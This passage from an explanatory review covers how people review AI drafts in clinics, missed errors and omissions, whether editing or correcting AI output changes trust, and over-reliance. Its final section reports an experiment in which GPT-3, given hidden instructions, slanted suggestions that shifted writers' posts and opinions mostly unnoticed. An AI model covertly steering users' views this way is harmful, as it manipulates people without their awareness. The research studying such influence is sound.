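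Of the 20 physicians, 19 still found the drafts helpful, 18 trusted the AI's performance, 16 said the drafts reduced their mental workload and 15 considered them safe to use. Since 19 of the 20 sent at least one reply with an error, at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had done so.

Biro and colleagues suggest several explanations, including automation bias, tiredness and a failure to consider other diagnoses once the draft contains a plausible one. They also point out that most of the drafts were correct, which may have made the physicians less watchful. The experiment didn't test any of these explanations.

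The experiment also had no group of physicians who wrote replies without drafts. Some doctors might give outdated vaccination advice or mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug even without a draft. It therefore shows how many errors remained after review, but not whether the drafts led to more errors than unaided writing would have.

The sample was small too. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true share of similar physicians who would miss it could plausibly be from about 40% to 85%. The patients were fictitious, so the participants may have taken less care than usual.

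### How many errors would remain?

The earlier error-rate formula gives a rough estimate of how much this kind of review helps. In the experiment, 4 of 18 drafts were wrong, so e is 0.22, and the physicians fixed about a third of the errors, so d is 0.33. The published summaries don't include f, the share of correct drafts that the physicians spoiled, so the table uses an assumed value of 1%.

The last column replaces the planted error rate with an assumed rate of 7%. This figure comes from a simulation included in the review by Hu and colleagues. Doctors assessed GPT-4's replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

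| Per 1,000 drafts | Error rate in the experiment (22%) | Assumed error rate (7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 222 | 70 |
| Errors fixed (d = 1/3) | 74 | 23 |
| Correct drafts spoiled (assumed f = 0.01) | 8 | 9 |
| Wrong replies sent | 156 | 56 |

Review reduces the number of wrong replies in both cases, but most of the errors remain. At the 22% error rate, the physicians would have to spoil nearly 10% of the correct drafts before their edits did more harm than good, and at 7% they would have to spoil 2.5%. Doctors probably spoil few replies by accident, so review is likely to help, but much less than a hospital might expect if it relies on review for safety.

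The calculation assumes that doctors review every draft and send it in some form. In practice, they ignore most drafts, which keeps some errors from reaching patients even if no one notices them.

### What happens in clinics

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), by Soumik Mandal and colleagues, is the largest field study covered here. The researchers analysed computer logs from 75 health professionals in New York between October 2023 and August 2024. The system drafted a reply to every incoming message, more than 55,000 in total, and the professionals started with the draft in 19.4% of cases. Usage rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved the instructions it gave the model.

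The next table compares this with three other studies in the review by Hu and colleagues. The San Diego study is *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024).

| Place | Participants | Share of drafts used | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 75 | 19.4% | Replies that began with a draft were about 7% faster |
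| Stanford | 162 | 20% | No change in time spent reading, writing or replying |
| San Diego | 122, of whom 52 received drafts | – | More time reading, no change in time replying |
| Colorado | 119 | 12% | Not measured, but over 90% of nurses felt more efficient |

In New York, replies that began with an AI draft took a median of 331 seconds, only slightly less than the 355 seconds for those written from scratch, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The difference may not be due to the drafts, because the professionals decided when to use one. If they chose drafts mainly for simple questions, those replies would have been faster anyway.

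The San Diego study provides better evidence on this point because it compared physicians with and without access to drafts. Those with access spent more time reading, wrote longer replies, and replied no faster. They often kept the draft's polite phrases and changed its substance.

Unused drafts also take time to read. In New York, 80% of the messages never received a reply, but the system drafted one for each of them. Mandal and colleagues couldn't tell whether people read the drafts they didn't use. They estimated that reading a draft adds 135% to the time it takes to read the patient's message, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. If a message takes 20 seconds to read (an assumed figure), reading an unused draft would take another 27 seconds, more than the 24 seconds a useful draft saves.

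This may help explain an odd result from a newer study, *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026). Clinics that adopted a drafting tool took longer to answer messages, but replies that used the drafts were faster. After-hours work did not fall.

Both results can be true. Suppose half of a clinic's messages are simple and take four minutes to answer, and half are difficult and take eight, for an average of six. With the tool, drafts cut the time for simple replies to 3.8 minutes. For difficult messages, doctors read the draft, discard it and start again, which takes 8.5 minutes. Replies that use a draft are now much faster than the others, but the average has risen to 6.15 minutes.

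The amount of editing also depends on the subject. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues. Messages that interpreted clinical information took the longest to edit individually, but changes to scheduling details took the most time overall because they were so frequent. A link to the appointment calendar might prevent many of the scheduling edits, but a doctor would still have to check the clinical interpretation.

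Drafts may be worth having even if they save no time. Clinicians' scores for workload and work exhaustion fell during the Stanford trial, but it had no comparison group, so the drafts may not have been the cause.

Clinicians in these field studies seem to edit more than the physicians in the planted-error experiment did. In another live trial from the review by Hu and colleagues, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with few or no changes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that almost all drafts needed editing before clinicians sent them.

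Frequent editing doesn't prove that people catch the errors in AI drafts. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that nurses at three hospitals in Taiwan revised about 50% to 86% of AI-drafted handover notes, depending on the hospital, month and shift. Some of those revisions may have corrected a dose, while others may have changed only the wording.

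### How much of a draft would a clinician keep?

A Dartmouth College study that drew attention in 2026 analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. The university's account of the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, states that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would need to write the replies themselves.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated editing by comparing each AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently. No clinician edited the drafts, and the study did not measure editing time. The researchers set aside 144,000 of the 146,000 conversations for training models, and tested the drafts on two sets of 300 real messages and one of 100 partly synthetic ones.

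A language model matched the sentences in the two texts. Draft sentences without a match counted as deletions, and clinician's sentences without a match counted as additions. The researchers then calculated three scores:

- **Precision** is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep.
- **Recall** is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains.
- **Edit-F1** combines the two: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

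Suppose a draft has ten sentences, the clinician's own reply has four, and two sentences match. Precision is 2/10, recall is 2/4 and edit-F1 is 0.29. The clinician would have to delete eight sentences and add two, making ten changes.

On the 300 real messages for which nurses wrote ideal replies, three small models without special adaptation averaged a precision of 0.07 and a recall of 0.26. To get to the nurse's reply, a clinician would have had to delete about 93% of the draft and write about three quarters of the reply. On the partly synthetic messages, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, using a prompt that described what good replies contain. Its edit-F1 was 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

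That reduction is relative to deleting the whole draft and then writing the reply. In the example, this would take 14 changes (ten deletions and four additions), so editing the draft with ten changes saves 29%, the same as the edit-F1 score. But a clinician without a draft only needs to write four sentences, so a draft can "reduce editing" by 29% and still require more changes than a blank page. Deleting a sentence is usually quicker than writing one, so the number of changes isn't enough to tell which approach takes longer.

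The method probably also overestimates how much clinicians would change, because it assumes they would turn the draft into exactly the reply they would have written themselves. Many would accept a different but adequate answer. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another's, the edit-F1 was only 0.24, so much of the difference between drafts and replies reflects personal preference. The best model's drafts matched a clinician's reply about as well as a colleague's reply did.

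Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, told Dartmouth that short drafts save the physicians he works with about 25% of their time. He guessed that doctors would benefit substantially only if they edited less than 30% of a draft. The team plans to measure actual editing time.

### When review removes most errors

The evidence on dictated medical notes is more encouraging. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI tools that write clinical notes, reports that human review reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018).

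Zhou and colleagues examined 217 notes that 144 physicians had dictated in 2016 at two US health organisations. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared every version with their own careful transcript of the recording. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's future care, including indirectly through billing or a lawsuit. In one case, the software transcribed "Rapamune", a drug that suppresses the immune system, as "Verapamil", a heart drug.

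| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 7.4 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the physician signed | 0.3 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

Transcriptionists reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, from 468 to 41, and the physicians then roughly halved what was left. Correcting such text was the transcriptionists' job, and they could compare it with a recording of what the physician had said. A doctor reviewing a drafted reply has no similar reference to check it against, and has to judge the medical content as well as the wording.

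The physicians also had the advantage of knowing what they had meant, because they had dictated the notes themselves. Even so, some apparently signed without reading closely. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a blank for the physician to fill in, and 16 of the signed notes still contained blanks. In three of those notes, the missing word was clinically significant.

The 7.8% figure is therefore a poor guide to newer tools that draft the note from the audio of a consultation. With most of these tools, only the clinician reviews the draft. The relevant part of the older study is the last step, in which physicians lowered the share of notes with a significant error from 14.7% to 7.8%. The newer tools also summarise the conversation, so they can omit details or add false ones in ways that plain transcription does not.

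### Why omissions are harder to catch

Doctors can catch a false statement in a draft by checking it, for example by comparing a dose with the patient's record. A missing warning is harder to catch because the doctor has to think of it without any prompt from the text, and a fluent draft can easily seem complete.

Both the transcriptionist and the physician missed one error in the dictated notes. The physician had prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours "PRN", meaning "as needed". The final note left out "PRN" but still read like a normal prescription, now for a dose every four hours whether or not the patient was in pain.

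AI-drafted replies to patients often leave out a question the doctor would ask. Dartmouth gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who complained of constant nausea. The AI drafted a reply suggesting that the medication might require a change in diet. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. Nothing in the draft was obviously false, so a doctor who only checked its statements could have approved it.

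Seegmiller and colleagues found that this pattern was general. The table shows how many replies contained each kind of content. The figures for AI drafts are averages over the three small unadapted models.

| Content of the reply | Clinicians | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment, such as explaining a test result | 34% | 89% |
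| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

The models usually offered an assessment and a plan where a clinician might first have asked for more information. After training on examples of better replies, 29% of drafts included questions about symptoms and 20% included questions about medication, both increases. Developers can therefore prevent some of these omissions before a doctor sees the draft.

In AI-written consultation notes, omissions also seem to be more common than inventions. O'Kane and colleagues report estimates that 1.47% of the sentences in such notes contained invented information, while the notes left out relevant information from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. However, 44% of the inventions could have caused major harm if left uncorrected, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

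There is less direct evidence that reviewers miss omissions more often than false statements. In the planted-error experiment, 15 of the 20 physicians missed the child's ketoacidosis, but at least 13 missed each of the other errors, including the misspelled medicine. With so few people, a difference of one or two means little. The signed versions of the dictated notes had 4.7% as many missing-word errors as the original speech-recognition text, and 3.7% as many added-word errors. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small, and most of these errors were medically trivial.

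A better test would plant omissions and false statements of equal seriousness in the same set of drafts. It would also have a second group of doctors answer the same messages without drafts, to measure how often doctors include the omitted questions or warnings on their own.

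## Does correcting a system make people trust it more?

Most of the physicians in the planted-error experiment considered the AI drafts safe, although they missed two thirds of the errors on average. Being able to change every word may have reassured them, but the experiment had no comparison group that couldn't edit the drafts. The headline experiment compared different amounts of control and found no significant difference in trust, but it had only ten people per group.

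Two larger and older experiments seem to contradict each other. In one, people were more willing to use a forecasting model if they could change its forecasts. In the other, people who corrected a face detector trusted it less than people who only judged its results. Neither involved a language model, but both tested the effect of control more directly than most studies of language models have.

### People prefer a forecast they can change

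Statistical models often forecast better than people do, yet many people avoid a model once they know it makes mistakes. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would be more willing to accept an imperfect model if they could modify its forecasts.

In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory used nine facts about each of 20 real high school students to estimate how the students had ranked on a mathematics test. A statistical model made estimates from the same facts. The researchers told participants that the model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and paid a bonus of up to $5 for accurate estimates.

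Before they began, participants in three of the four groups had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own. The groups differed in how much they could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use them. The researchers then repeated the experiment online with 816 people and tighter limits on changes.

| Experiment | Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model |
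|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | None | 32% |
| Laboratory | Any change, but only to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Laboratory | Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 76% |
| Online | None | 47% |
| Online | Up to 2 percentiles on each forecast | 68% |
| Online | Up to 5 percentiles on each forecast | 71% |
| Online | Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 71% |

Being able to change a forecast by two percentiles was enough to win over many participants, even though such a change makes little difference when the forecast is typically off by 17.5. Participants who could change forecasts by up to two percentiles changed them by only 1.3 on average, and those who could change them by up to ten changed them by only 5. They seem to have cared more about having some control than about how much they had.

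People are more willing to use forecasts they can adjust, whether the forecasts come from a model or another person. In a further experiment, letting people make small changes raised the share who chose the model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

### More users, smaller errors

In both main experiments, the groups that could change the model's forecasts made smaller errors, even though their changes often made the forecasts worse. They did better because more of their members used the model, which forecast better than they did.

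A simple formula shows when this trade is worthwhile. If a share u of the group uses the model, with an average error of a after any changes, and the rest forecast alone with an average error of h, the group's average error is

u·a + (1 − u)·h.

A third experiment, with 818 people and the same task, gives values for a and h. After a first round, participants chose a method for ten more forecasts. Their average errors were 18.2 percentiles with the unchanged model, 17.9 with changes of up to ten percentiles, 20.3 with unlimited changes and 24.5 when they forecast alone. The table combines these errors with the online choice rates, on the assumption that 71% would also choose a model they could change without limit.

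| Changes allowed | Share using the model | Their average error | Group's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 18.2 | 21.5 |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 17.9 | 19.8 |
| Unlimited | 71% | 20.3 | 21.5 |

Allowing small changes to the forecasts reduces the group's error by almost two percentiles. Unlimited changes make the forecasts worse by enough to cancel the benefit of having more users. This is only a rough estimate, because participants chose their own methods and the most accurate forecasters may have preferred a particular one.

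Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found a similar effect with a different task. They asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a rental service would hire out in a given hour. When people could change the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 74% chose to use the model, compared with 51% when they could not change its predictions. The average error was 128 bicycles in the group that could not make changes, 110 in the group limited to changes of 50, and 100 in a group that saw every prediction and could change it freely.

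The model's average error was about 80, so most participants would have done better by accepting its predictions. But 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions.

About half of the participants also saw charts of how the model used the weather and the time of day. The charts made no significant difference to whether people chose the model (64% chose it with the charts and 60% without). In this task, giving people a little control over the model increased their use of it more than explaining it did.

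### Correcting a face detector lowers trust

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) asked 153 people to review 90 images in three rounds of 30. The researchers had drawn boxes to mark every human face, but presented them as a program's work. They planted mistakes in 18 of the images, such as a missed face or a box around some other object.

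All participants judged whether each image was right or wrong. One group also had to correct the mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. The researchers told this group that the program would learn from the corrections, and added a 45-second pause between rounds to make the supposed update believable. The other group's answers would go to the researchers only at the end.

The researchers decided in advance whether each participant would see accuracy rise from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, stay at 80%, or fall from 90% to 70%, so the corrections had no effect on the later images. Every participant saw 18 mistakes in total.

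After each round, participants estimated the detector's accuracy. At the end, they rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that the system performs reliably, that its output is as good as a highly competent person's, and that what it does is easy to follow. The average of these three ratings was the measure of trust.

| Measure | Effect of having to correct the detector | Test result |
|---|---|---|
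| Trust | Lower | F(1,147) = 7.61, p < 0.01 |
| Estimated accuracy | Lower | F(1,147) = 6.99, p < 0.01 |

The F value compares the difference between groups with the variation among people within them. Values this large would be unlikely if correcting had no effect. But correcting had only a modest effect on trust, accounting for about 5% of the variation in the ratings.

Honeycutt and colleagues found that correcting the detector lowered people's trust in it whether its accuracy rose, stayed the same or fell. They had expected people to trust it more if it seemed to learn from them and less if it didn't. Participants noticed the changes in accuracy, and those who saw it rise were more likely than those who saw no change to believe that the system had used their corrections properly, but they didn't trust it significantly more.

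Honeycutt and colleagues' proposed explanation is that correcting errors makes them more memorable. Participants could confirm a correct image and move on, but had to redraw the boxes on a wrong one. If a confirmation took three seconds and a correction took ten, the 72 correct images would take 216 seconds and the 18 wrong ones would take 180. Errors would make up 20% of the images but 45% of the time, so a person who judges from memory may overestimate how common errors are.

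Participants may also have resented the extra work. The experiment didn't test either explanation. A follow-up could have people redraw the boxes on correct images too, so that agreeing took as much effort as correcting. If errors stand out because they take longer to correct, the difference in trust should shrink.

### Why the results differ

Part of the answer may be that people can choose a system without rating it highly. The option to override a system is most valuable when its user expects mistakes, so a translator may choose a tool that lets her edit its drafts because she doesn't trust them.

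This can't be the whole explanation, because Dietvorst and colleagues also collected ratings. In their third experiment, they assigned people to use the model's forecasts either unchanged or with the option to change them. People who could make changes were more satisfied with the process, though not significantly more confident that it had performed well. They also had more confidence in the model relative to their confidence in themselves. For the next round, 30% of them chose to use the model's forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to change them.

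Participants who could not change the model's forecasts had made none of their own, so they got no feedback on how well they forecast. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to these participants' preference for their own judgement. Some of the apparent rise in confidence in the model among those who could make changes may therefore be a loss of confidence in themselves.

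The forecasters could also leave a number alone, while people in the correcting group of the face experiment had to fix every mistake they saw. Honeycutt and colleagues note that feedback is optional in many real systems and that this might change its effect on trust. Someone who corrects only the mistakes that matter to them would spend less time on errors, but might make corrections only when already annoyed.

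The corrections also had different purposes. A forecaster's correction changed only one number, while participants in the face experiment believed they were teaching the detector, so they could see each new mistake as a failure to learn. If this were the main reason they lost trust, trust should have recovered when the detector improved, but there was no sign of that in the experiment.

Giving people influence over how a model works can make them less reluctant to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) let some participants choose the learning algorithm or the facts that a model used, and let others change its output. Choosing the algorithm reduced algorithm aversion, but choosing the facts did not, and combining control over the model with control over its output had no additional effect. They only partly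 confirmed earlier findings about changing the output, and reported problems in reproducing them. Choosing an algorithm is quite different from teaching by correction, because it doesn't require anyone to look at the model's mistakes one by one.

Another possibility is that people could recognise mistakes in only one of the tasks. Anyone can see that a box has missed a face, so every correction is evidence that the person is better at the task than the machine. A forecaster who changes a student's predicted rank from 60 to 65 doesn't yet know whether the change is right, and feedback later shows how large the errors were.

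Corrections to a language model's text can resemble either case. A misspelled name is as obvious as a missed face, but a doctor may not be able to tell quickly whether a plausible diagnosis is wrong. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by keeping the task the same and varying whether corrections are optional and whether participants are told that their corrections train the model. It would need to measure both ratings and later choices.

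### Hippo: editing the model's reasoning

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Hippo, a prototype that lets users edit a language model's reasoning before the model answers. DeepSeek-R1 produces the reasoning, and a second model, GPT-4o, divides it into topics and displays them as a branching tree. Users can add, edit, delete or regenerate any part.

The program also pauses where the reasoning depends on something only the user knows. If the question is where to go for spring break, it may prompt the user for a budget. When the user has finished, the program puts the edited reasoning back into the model's input as if the model had written it, and the model continues with an answer.

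Sixteen people used both Hippo and a simpler version that showed the reasoning as ordinary text, which they could also edit. They asked for advice on two dilemmas: whether to take over the finances of parents in cognitive decline, and whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food. Afterwards they rated nine statements from 1 to 7, six of which are shown in the table.

| Average rating | Plain text | Hippo | p |
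|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Awareness of its assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in one's own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |
| Willingness to use the system in future | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |

The increase in control is fairly convincing because its p-value is below about 0.006, the threshold a Bonferroni correction would set for nine comparisons. The increase in confidence does not meet that threshold, so it is not convincing. The confidence question was also about the person's own decision, not their trust in the model.

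Both versions allowed editing, so the study doesn't show the effect of being able to edit by itself. In the plain-text version, only four people added their own experiences or opinions, and one said they didn't know where to start. Hippo paused to show users where their input would help, and these pauses may account for more of the difference than the freedom to edit.

Seven people read the final answer more cautiously with Hippo, seven less cautiously, and two about the same. One person trusted the answer because they expected it to match the feedback they had given. Another took the repeated requests for confirmation as a sign that the model wasn't very good. That reaction resembles the result of the face experiment, in which having to help the system lowered people's opinion of it.

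Pang and colleagues did not test accuracy, and the dilemmas have no correct answers. They also did not systematically check how the model used people's edits. They warn that someone could steer the model with mistaken or biased feedback, get a harmful answer and become more confident in it.

### PISTA: editing the steps of a spreadsheet agent

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested accuracy in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*. Their system, PISTA, is an agent inside Microsoft Excel that pauses after each important step, explains what it has done, and shows the formula and cells involved. The user can ask a question or edit that step.

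If an edit affects later steps, PISTA redoes those steps in a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison. For example, a user could tell it to apply a price formula only to the first seven orders without rewriting the whole request. This avoids a problem with web agents, where parts of the old request may remain in place after a user redirects them.

Sixteen people completed one spreadsheet task with PISTA and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. The tasks involved looking up prices, calculating revenue and removing duplicates, and each had five requirements.

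| Average per session | All changes at once | PISTA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 50% | 53% |
| Problems detected | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Words per prompt | 27.6 | 12.9 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 2.94 | 4.38 |

With PISTA, users wrote significantly shorter prompts than with the other version and gave significantly fuller explanations of what the agent had done. They also felt more in control, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the finished spreadsheet. But they met about as many requirements with either version. With only 16 users, the study could have missed a moderate gain or loss in accuracy.

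The count of problems is hard to interpret because it includes some that the tool pointed out and doesn't show how many went unnoticed. PISTA's users may have found a larger share of the problems, or there may have been more to find.

The evidence on trust comes from interviews because the questionnaire covered control and understanding, not trust. According to Sabouri and colleagues, participants trusted PISTA's output more "not because it was more accurate" but because they had watched the agent produce it. One participant kept checking the output by hand and still trusted it more. Another felt less need to check thoroughly and saw this as an advantage for using the tool at work.

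Greater trust would be an advantage only if the output needed less checking. On average, both versions left almost half of the requirements unmet. Sabouri and colleagues argue that taking part in each step helps users trust the agent when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. Their study did not show this, because it did not compare people's trust in correct and incorrect steps.

### Trust should match reliability

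Higher trust can lead people to accept bad output as well as good. The goal is for people to trust the system when it is right and distrust it when it is wrong, which researchers call calibrated trust.

Suppose a share r of a system's outputs is right. A user trusts a share t of the right outputs and a share w of the wrong ones. The share of outputs that the user judges correctly is

r·t + (1 − r)(1 − w).

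If an editing feature makes people trust everything a little more, t and w both rise by the same amount, say δ. The share judged correctly then changes by

r·δ − (1 − r)·δ = (2r − 1)·δ.

If users become ten percentage points more likely to trust any output, right or wrong, the share they judge correctly rises by eight points when the system is right 90% of the time but falls by two points when it is right only 40% of the time.

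Whether a general rise in trust helps also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If accepting a wrong output does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the rise helps only when r, the share of outputs that are right, is greater than k/(k + 1). In a clinic where accepting a wrong reply is nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the system would have to be right more than 90% of the time for more trust to help.

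This explains why greater use of the forecasting model was a good result. The model forecast better than most participants, so they gained by relying on it. It also means the loss of trust in the face detector was not necessarily bad. If people who only judged the images overestimated the detector, correcting it may have given the other participants a more accurate view of it.

As with reliance, users can trust the right proportion of outputs and still misjudge many of them. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and a user trusts 80% of its outputs at random. The user judges 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them correctly, while someone who trusts them all judges 80% correctly. Better judgement requires a larger gap between how often users trust right outputs and how often they trust wrong ones. Corrections could widen that gap if users learn from them which kinds of output tend to be wrong,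 but they could also make users trust every output more.

### A larger test with an everyday assistant

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured calibrated trust in an experiment with 248 people. A language-model agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

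After each stage, participants said whether they trusted the plan or the execution to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted an answer as calibrated if the person trusted a correct plan or result, or distrusted a faulty one. Three of the six original plans were correct. The table compares people who could change nothing with people who could change both the plan and the actions.

| Task | Original plan | Correct results, no control | Correct results, full control | Calibrated trust in the plan, no control | Calibrated trust in the plan, full control |
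|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 13% | 11% | 27% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 75% | 21% | 17% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 44% | 52% | 10% | 7% |
| Alarms | Correct | 95% | 82% | 94% | 90% |
| Flights | Correct | 98% | 90% | 87% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 22% | 81% | 75% |
| Average | | 54% | 56% | 51% | 50% |

Control did not improve calibrated trust in the plans. Half of the plans were correct, so without editing, a person who trusted every plan would have scored 50%. The actual average without editing was 51%. Most people trusted the plans whether or not the plans were correct. Control also made no significant difference to calibrated trust in the execution or to general trust in the system, which participants rated on a questionnaire at the end.

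The effect on results depended on what needed fixing. The currency plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Some people who could edit the plan separated the two. For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct but the agent often picked an unsuitable itinerary, and people could fix this only if they could control the agent's actions.

Editing tended to make plans worse when they were already correct. On a scale from 1 to 5, the three correct plans started at 5 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. For the alarms, editing the plan also significantly reduced the share of correct results. The earlier error formula would predict this, since a correct plan has no errors for the user to fix and edits can introduce new ones. Current agents are much more capable than GPT-3.5-turbo and probably produce fewer flawed plans, so unnecessary edits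 may now be the greater risk on simple tasks like these.

In a study by He and colleagues, people who tended to trust automated systems also trusted the agent more. They were no better at completing the tasks, and slightly worse at telling whether the agent had carried them out correctly.

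## Experiments on over-reliance and ways to reduce it

Most people in the plan-editing experiment trusted the agent's plans whether or not the plans were correct. Experience might reduce this over-reliance, since people who have seen a system fail should rely on it less, or at least check its work. Researchers have tested this idea and interventions such as making people decide before they see the AI's answer. They have also found that suggested phrases can change a writer's opinions without the writer noticing.

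### Does seeing errors make people more careful?

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams of the kind used in project plans. For each diagram, participants saw a sketch and a written prompt, guessed whether the tool would succeed, and then saw the result. The six groups differed in how many times the tool failed (one, three or five) and in whether it failed on the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones.

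Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The program drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Because a bid affects only whether people buy, not the price, they do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them. The chance is worth 50 × p cents to someone who expects the tool to succeed with probability p and cares only about average winnings. The middle column of the table applies this formula to the success rate participants had just seen.

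| Failures in ten attempts | Value of using the tool at that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

Seeing more errors significantly lowered people's bids, but only by 6 cents, while the tool's value fell by 20 cents. People who had seen one failure bid far less than the tool seemed to be worth, while those who had seen five bid nearly as much as it seemed to be worth. Some caution was reasonable, because participants had to write their own prompts, and a poor prompt can fail even with a good tool.

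The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to deter people more than failures on hard ones, because they make a tool seem unpredictable. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). Failures on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI more, as measured by a questionnaire. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five failures on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

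A lower bid does not necessarily mean more careful checking, since someone who uses a tool less often may still accept whatever it produces. The program told participants which attempts had failed, so they never had to find an error themselves. Researchers could test checking directly by showing people some obvious errors, planting subtle ones in later output, and counting how many they look up.

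### How suggested phrases steer a writer

In a pilot study (Bhat, Agashe and Joshi, 2021, *How do people interact with biased text prediction models while writing?*), six people wrote film reviews in an editor that suggested the next few words whenever they paused for half a second. The suggestions came from GPT-2, an early language model, which the researchers had trained further on positive reviews, negative reviews or both.

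Participants accepted a phrase if it was "more or less" what they wanted to say, and often deleted it later. Most noticed that the suggestions were slanted, and one person, whose review and suggestions were both negative, complained that they made the meaning "more extreme". But participants often said the slant had not influenced them. Readers who saw only the reviews guessed each writer's rating of the film to within 0.7 points, and their errors did not consistently follow the slant. The pilot therefore gives no sign that the suggestions changed anyone's verdict, but six people are too few to rule it out.

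A much larger experiment did find an effect. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 US adults to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which had been given hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. The program inserted one instruction before the participant's text and another just before their latest sentence, because the model otherwise tended to follow the writer's opinion.

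People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally strong opposite effect. Haste explains only part of the shift. Writers who finished in under 160 seconds shifted the most, but those who took four to six minutes still shifted about half as far.

The writers' own views also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. The critical assistant shifted views by a similar amount in the opposite direction. Few writers noticed any of this, as the next table shows.

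| | Assistant shared the writer's opinion | Assistant opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Said the suggestions were not balanced | 10% | 30% |
| Said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument | 34% | about 20% |

These percentages are approximate because the researchers asked people about their earlier views only after the task, when the suggestions had already slightly influenced their answers.

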